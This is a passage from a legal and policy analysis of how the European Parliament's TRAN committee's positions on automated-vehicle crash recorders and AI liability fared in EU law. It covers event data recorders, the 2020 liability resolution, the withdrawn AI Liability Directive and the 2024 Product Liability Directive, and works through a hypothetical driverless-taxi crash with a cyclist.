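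TRAN's report supported a measure on crash recorders that was already under way. FIA Region I (2017), which represents motoring clubs, noted that the Commission was already considering recorders for all vehicles. It also described a Commission study in which the data were expected to help establish liability for highly and fully autonomous vehicles. The Commission formally proposed the measure in May 2018, two months before Van de Camp's draft, which cites the proposal. IMCO then led on the regulation in Parliament.

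The recorder stores the vehicle's speed, braking, position and tilt on the road, and the state of its safety systems. Drivers cannot switch it off. It continually overwrites old data and keeps a record only when a collision triggers it. This fits TRAN's demand that recorders not track people permanently.

The regulation also bars recorders from storing the last four digits of the part of the vehicle identification number that distinguishes one vehicle from another, or any other information that could identify the vehicle, its owner or its holder. But recorders must allow the vehicle's type, variant and version to be identified, including the safety systems fitted. Researchers can then compare how different models perform without knowing whose car crashed.

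National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis, including for the approval of vehicle systems. The regulation's recitals describe the aim as analysing road safety and assessing how well particular measures work, not deciding who should pay compensation.

Under the Commission's detailed rules, someone with the right equipment can read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port, or directly from the recorder if the crash has broken the port. Wireless access is not allowed. Manufacturers must explain to approval authorities how to retrieve and interpret the data and, if an authority asks, must also give this information to interested makers of diagnostic tools. Manufacturers may not make the data available with information that would link it to an individual.

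The European Transport Safety Council's *Car black boxes will be virtually useless to safety researchers* (2022) criticised the rules' ban on retrieving the location, date and time of a crash. Without the location, researchers cannot tell whether 50 km/h was a safe speed for the road. A court would have the same difficulty if it had only the recorder's data.

### Can the data settle a liability claim?

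The ordinary recorder could help with some parts of a claim. For example, a record showing no braking is useful evidence against a driver's claim to have braked at once. Although the data are anonymous, an expert who takes them from a wrecked car knows which car they came from. If the record has no date or time, it may be harder to show that it belongs to this crash and not an earlier one.

It is less clear whether a civil court may use the data at all. Global Fleet's *all new vehicles must have black box crash recorders* states that authorities may use the data only for accident analysis and research, and that nobody may share them with insurers. That fits the regulation's stated purpose. But the regulation mainly governs how manufacturers build vehicles, and it does not expressly forbid a court from ordering an expert to examine a car. National courts could reasonably disagree.

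The cyclist may also find that the recorder kept no data. It may save data only when a collision deploys an airbag or sharply changes the car's speed, and a car can seriously injure a cyclist without doing either. Bonnets that lift to protect pedestrians can trigger the recorder too, but many cars do not have them.

Even a complete record mainly shows what the car did, not why. It might show that the car failed to brake, but not whether the driving system mistook a cyclist for a shadow. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators relied on camera footage from inside and outside the car as well as data about how it was driving, which was much more than an ordinary recorder would have given them.

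Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council regulation requires additional recorders for automated vehicles and leaves the technical details to the Commission. Under the UN's vehicle rules, which the EU uses for much of its own vehicle law, this is a separate device called a data storage system for automated driving. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021) sets out the UN working group's objectives, which include establishing the cause of any crash and the status of both the driving system and the driver. These objectives are much closer to what TRAN wanted from a recorder.

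The UN's rules for automated lane-keeping systems require a dated and timed entry whenever the system switches on or off, or prompts the driver to take over. After a level 3 crash, these entries could show whether the car gave the driver enough warning, which is the main question. They would not show whether the software had a defect, so a claim against the manufacturer would still need other evidence.

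The motoring clubs had supported separate storage before TRAN's report. FIA Region I wanted legislators to consider it from level 3 upwards, with no cameras and with monitoring only while the automated mode was on. These restrictions limit the intrusion on privacy but exclude the kind of footage that helped investigators in the Uber case.

Work on the technical standards continues. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* lists further stages for the ordinary recorder in March 2027 and November 2028. According to the report, the guidance on automated driving data has moved into a UN regulation on automated driving systems.

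Better data will help an injured cyclist only if the cyclist can obtain them. The UN lane-keeping rules leave access to the data to national and regional law. Since 2017, Germany has required the keeper of an automated car to arrange for its stored data to be given to third parties who need them to pursue or defend a claim after an accident. TRAN never asked for a similar EU rule, although such a rule would have helped an injured cyclist more than a general duty to install recorders.

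## How much of TRAN's position reached EU law?

Very little of TRAN's position reached EU law, as far as the documents show. Parliament's 2020 resolution on AI liability reversed TRAN's order of responsibility and capped compensation, and the Commission never proposed the regulation Parliament asked for. The 2024 Product Liability Directive gives an injured cyclist some of the help TRAN wanted in proving a claim, but it is closer to what IMCO had requested.

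TRAN adopted its opinion on 14 July 2020, so that opinion cannot be the source of anything already in JURI's draft of 4 May or in the amendments that JURI's members tabled later that month. But TRAN's own draft was also circulating by May, so the dates don't rule out earlier influence.

### What Parliament asked for in 2020

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) includes the full text of the regulation Parliament wanted. JURI was the lead committee, and TRAN and IMCO gave ordinary opinions.

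The regulation would have covered two kinds of operator and left producers to the Product Liability Directive. A frontend operator, such as a taxi company, benefits from the system's use and has some control over the risk. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support.

Operators of high-risk AI would have been strictly liable, with force majeure as their only defence. They could not have avoided liability by showing that they took care or that the system acted autonomously. They would also have needed liability insurance, but an existing compulsory motor policy would have been enough if it covered the amounts in the regulation.

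Operators of all other AI would have been liable only if at fault, but the law would have presumed fault. An operator could rebut the presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates.

Parliament made several changes to JURI's draft, which is also titled *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020).

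| | JURI's draft, May 2020 | Resolution, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers to the victim | The "deployer", who decides on the system's use | Frontend and backend operators, unless product liability law already covers the backend operator |
| Cap for death or injury | €10 million in total for all victims | €2 million |
| Cap for property damage | €2 million in total for all victims | €1 million, which also applies to serious immaterial harm that causes economic loss |
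| List of high-risk AI | Five types of system, three of them in transport | Blank |

The new caps are badly drafted. The €2 million seems to be a limit for each victim, since the recitals refer to the harm of "a single person". But Article 5 reduces each victim's compensation if the victims' combined claims exceed the maximum, so that the total stays within it. If a taxi injured five people at a bus stop, they might therefore get up to €2 million each, or up to €2 million between them.

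On either reading, Parliament had abandoned its January 2019 opposition to caps, and the TRAN opinion's call for full compensation had no visible effect.

### Did JURI take anything from TRAN?

TRAN's most likely influence was on the list of high-risk systems annexed to JURI's draft. The list included drones, vehicles at SAE levels 4 and 5, and autonomous traffic management systems, along with autonomous robots and machines that clean public places. TRAN objected to classifying whole sectors such as transport as high-risk in advance. In the report that JURI then sent to the full Parliament, the annex was empty (European Parliament, 2020).

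TRAN may have contributed to this, but the evidence is weak. JURI removed the robots and cleaning machines as well, so it wasn't responding only to a concern about transport. At least one amendment tabled in JURI in May, which Parltrack reproduces, would already have left the Commission to draw up the list.

JURI also kept the sector-based approach that TRAN disliked. Under paragraph 15 of the resolution, anyone deciding whether an AI system is high-risk must take its sector into account, wording that came from an amendment within JURI. The regulation would still have listed "critical sectors". Not everyone in TRAN objected to singling out transport. One amendment to its opinion described transport as a sector with higher risks to life and health, and included a call for specific liability rules.

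JURI reversed TRAN's order of responsibility, which put the producer first and the operator second. Under the resolution, the victim claims against the operator, which can then try to recover the money from the producer. JURI chose this order because the operator will often be the first party the victim can identify. For example, a cyclist can read the operator's name on the side of a taxi but may not know who wrote its software.

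Other similarities were already in JURI's draft in May. An operator had to pay the victim in full before seeking money from anyone else, which served TRAN's aim of quick compensation. A user of an AI system was liable under the regulation only if they also counted as its deployer, which resembled TRAN's protection for drivers.

Both committees based an operator's liability on its control over the risk, and JURI's switch from "deployer" to "operator" brought its vocabulary closer to TRAN's. Both probably drew on a 2019 report by an expert group advising the Commission, which JURI's draft cites. The report recommended strict liability for whichever operator has more control and distinguished between frontend and backend operators.

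The resolution goes further than TRAN on access to data. Parliament wanted victims to be able to use an AI system's data as evidence, whereas JURI's draft had mentioned this only for deployers. Parliament also asked the Commission to assess how investigators could obtain and use data from high-risk systems.

IMCO's influence on the resolution is much clearer. Its opinion asked the Commission to consider reversing the burden of proof for harm from new digital technologies "in clearly defined cases", and the resolution repeats this request almost word for word. TRAN's opinion gave JURI no argument for such a change because it was mistaken about who already carried the burden.

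### The 2021 motor insurance revision

The Motor Insurance Directive was the law closest to TRAN's ideas on insurance, but TRAN had no formal part in revising it. IMCO led the revision, and Parliament's record of the procedure lists JURI as the only committee asked for an opinion.

The revision, which lawmakers adopted in November 2021, mostly concerns other matters, such as paying victims when an insurer becomes insolvent. It defines a vehicle by its means of propulsion, speed and weight, regardless of who drives it, so a driverless taxi needs insurance like any other car. But the revision did not introduce the no-fault insurance that Parliament had suggested in TRAN's 2018 report, and it left liability to national law.

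The directive requires the Commission to report by the end of 2030 on how it is working, including for autonomous and semi-autonomous vehicles. TRAN had asked for much the same thing in July 2020, when it called for further analysis of whether the directive needed adapting to automated functions. The review clause may reflect TRAN's influence, but lawmakers often include new technology in such clauses, and TRAN's request was too general to be recognisable in the final wording.

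### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission answered the 2020 resolution in September 2022 with two proposals, one on AI liability and one on product liability. Parliament had asked for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to take out insurance. The proposed AI Liability Directive concerned fault-based claims and contained neither requirement. The Commission promised only to reconsider strict liability and insurance after five years.

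The proposal would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could also, in some circumstances, have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. But the claimant would usually still have had to prove the breach, so the proposal would not have helped claimants much against a taxi company that had bought an approved vehicle and maintained it properly.

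The proposed AI liability directive had little in common with TRAN's position. It set no order of responsibility between producers and operators, and it did not change existing EU rules on transport liability. JURI led on the proposal, and the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* also cites an opinion from IMCO.

Members disagreed about whether the directive was needed. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes a lively first exchange in IMCO on 28 January 2025. Two weeks later the Commission announced it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It formally withdrew the proposal that October.

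### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

The other proposal, which IMCO and JURI handled jointly in Parliament, became law as the 2024 directive. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products.

Software now clearly counts as a product, whether a company sells it separately or builds it into a car. A manufacturer is also responsible for defects that arise after the sale from software updates it controls, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products.

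The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume a defect if any of the following applies:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
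- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

This is a compromise between the 1985 rule and TRAN's idea that the producer should have to prove it was not responsible. But it is closer to IMCO's 2020 opinion. IMCO had asked the Commission to consider making producers record how their technology operates, and presuming a producer liable if it refused the victim reasonable access to those records. IMCO had also questioned whether a producer's liability should be limited to defects present when the product went on sale, and asked the Commission to clarify whether digital content was a product. TRAN made none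 of these requests.

Member states must transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot apply the directive itself against a private carmaker. An injured cyclist there could have to claim under rules close to those of 1985 until the national parliament acts.

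### A driverless taxi injures a cyclist

Suppose a new level 4 taxi enters service in January 2027. Its software fails to recognise a cyclist at a junction, and the taxi hits her. She needs lifelong care, and her losses come to €3 million. One company built the taxi and its software, and another runs the taxi service.

| | TRAN's 2020 opinion | 2020 resolution | Law from 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
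| Who pays first | The manufacturer | The taxi company or its insurer | Usually the taxi's motor insurer, if national law makes the taxi company liable |
| What the cyclist must prove | Not stated, but probably her injury and that the taxi caused it | Her injury and that the AI system caused it | Against the insurer, whatever national law requires; against the manufacturer, damage, defect and causation, with the help of presumptions |
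| How the defendant can escape | By proving that it was not responsible | Force majeure if the taxi is high-risk; otherwise also by proving that it took care | The manufacturer can rebut the presumptions or prove a defence |
| Limit for injury | None | €2 million if the taxi is high-risk; otherwise national law | None against the manufacturer; national law may limit other claims |

Under TRAN's opinion, the manufacturer could hardly clear itself, because its own software caused the crash, so it should pay the full €3 million.

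Under the resolution, the result depends on the list that Parliament left blank. If the Commission had added level 4 vehicles to it, as JURI originally wanted, the taxi company would be strictly liable, but only for €2 million. The cyclist would have to seek the remaining €1 million through another claim, such as one against the manufacturer under the 1985 directive.

If level 4 vehicles were not on the list, the taxi company could avoid liability under the regulation by proving that it had monitored the taxi and installed every update. The cyclist would then have to rely on the manufacturer or on any stricter national traffic law. Parliament also included strict liability for unlisted systems that cause repeated incidents with serious harm, but this would do little for the first person the taxi hit.

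Under the actual law, how the cyclist can get compensation still depends on the country. In Germany the keeper's insurer pays her and can then claim against the manufacturer. In Ireland, where liability for road accidents rests on negligence, she may struggle to show that the taxi company did anything wrong. Her better claim may be against the manufacturer under the 2024 directive.

If the taxi drove straight into her in broad daylight, a court might well find an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. If she was cycling without lights on a wet night, she would probably need the manufacturer's data and the presumption for complex cases. The manufacturer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Some countries may exclude this defence.

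The German insurer can also use these rules, because the directive allows claims by anyone who has taken over the victim's rights. That should give insurers more reason to recover money from manufacturers. As under the 1985 directive, the taxi company is generally not liable unless it counts as a producer, which it now may if it substantially modifies the vehicle.

### Tesla's supervised system

In April 2026 the Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised driving system. The driver must still watch the road and, as in any level 2 car, may be at fault for failing to step in. Dutch law also makes a vehicle's owner liable to cyclists except in cases of force majeure, so the motor insurer would normally pay.

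The driver's duty to supervise doesn't rule out a claim against Tesla. Under both product liability directives, a manufacturer remains liable to the victim for a defect even if someone else's carelessness contributed to the damage. The 1985 directive still covers cars put on the market before the new directive applies, unless a later software update changes them enough to count as new products.

It is unclear whether TRAN's opinion would have protected a Tesla driver, because its language versions differ. In the Spanish version from the European Parliament, drivers are not liable if they legitimately used the AI systems in their vehicles, which could include a supervised system like Tesla's. The Slovene version annexed to JURI's report protects only drivers who lawfully used "fully automated" driving systems, which would exclude Tesla's because it expects a human to supervise.

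### Should the EU try again?

With the AI Liability Directive gone, the EU has no general rules on when the operator of an AI system must compensate a victim. Andrea Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a July 2025 study for JURI, favours strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator liable to the victim. The injured cyclist would know which company to claim against, and that company would know it had to insure. However, the operator might pay for another company's mistake and fail to recover the money. Lawmakers would also have to decide which systems are high-risk, a decision Parliament left to the Commission in 2020.

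The full Parliament returned to the argument on 22 October 2026, in a debate on a global framework for AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability legislation. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal of the 2022 proposal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers how companies develop and test AI.

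Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. The centre-right argues more broadly that Europe needs less regulation. The Commission withdrew the 2022 proposal partly to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

Kokalari's argument is not very convincing for automated cars. The AI Act aims to make AI safe, does not settle who compensates an injured person, and leaves most vehicle requirements to separate law. But van Sparrentak's comparison is also weaker for cars than it would have been a few years ago, because the maker of a new car's software will soon be liable for defects much as the maker of a charger is. The larger gap concerns operators such as the taxi company. All three members had voted in July 2020 for the opinion in which IMCO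 asked the Commission to assess a separate strict liability regime for high-risk AI.
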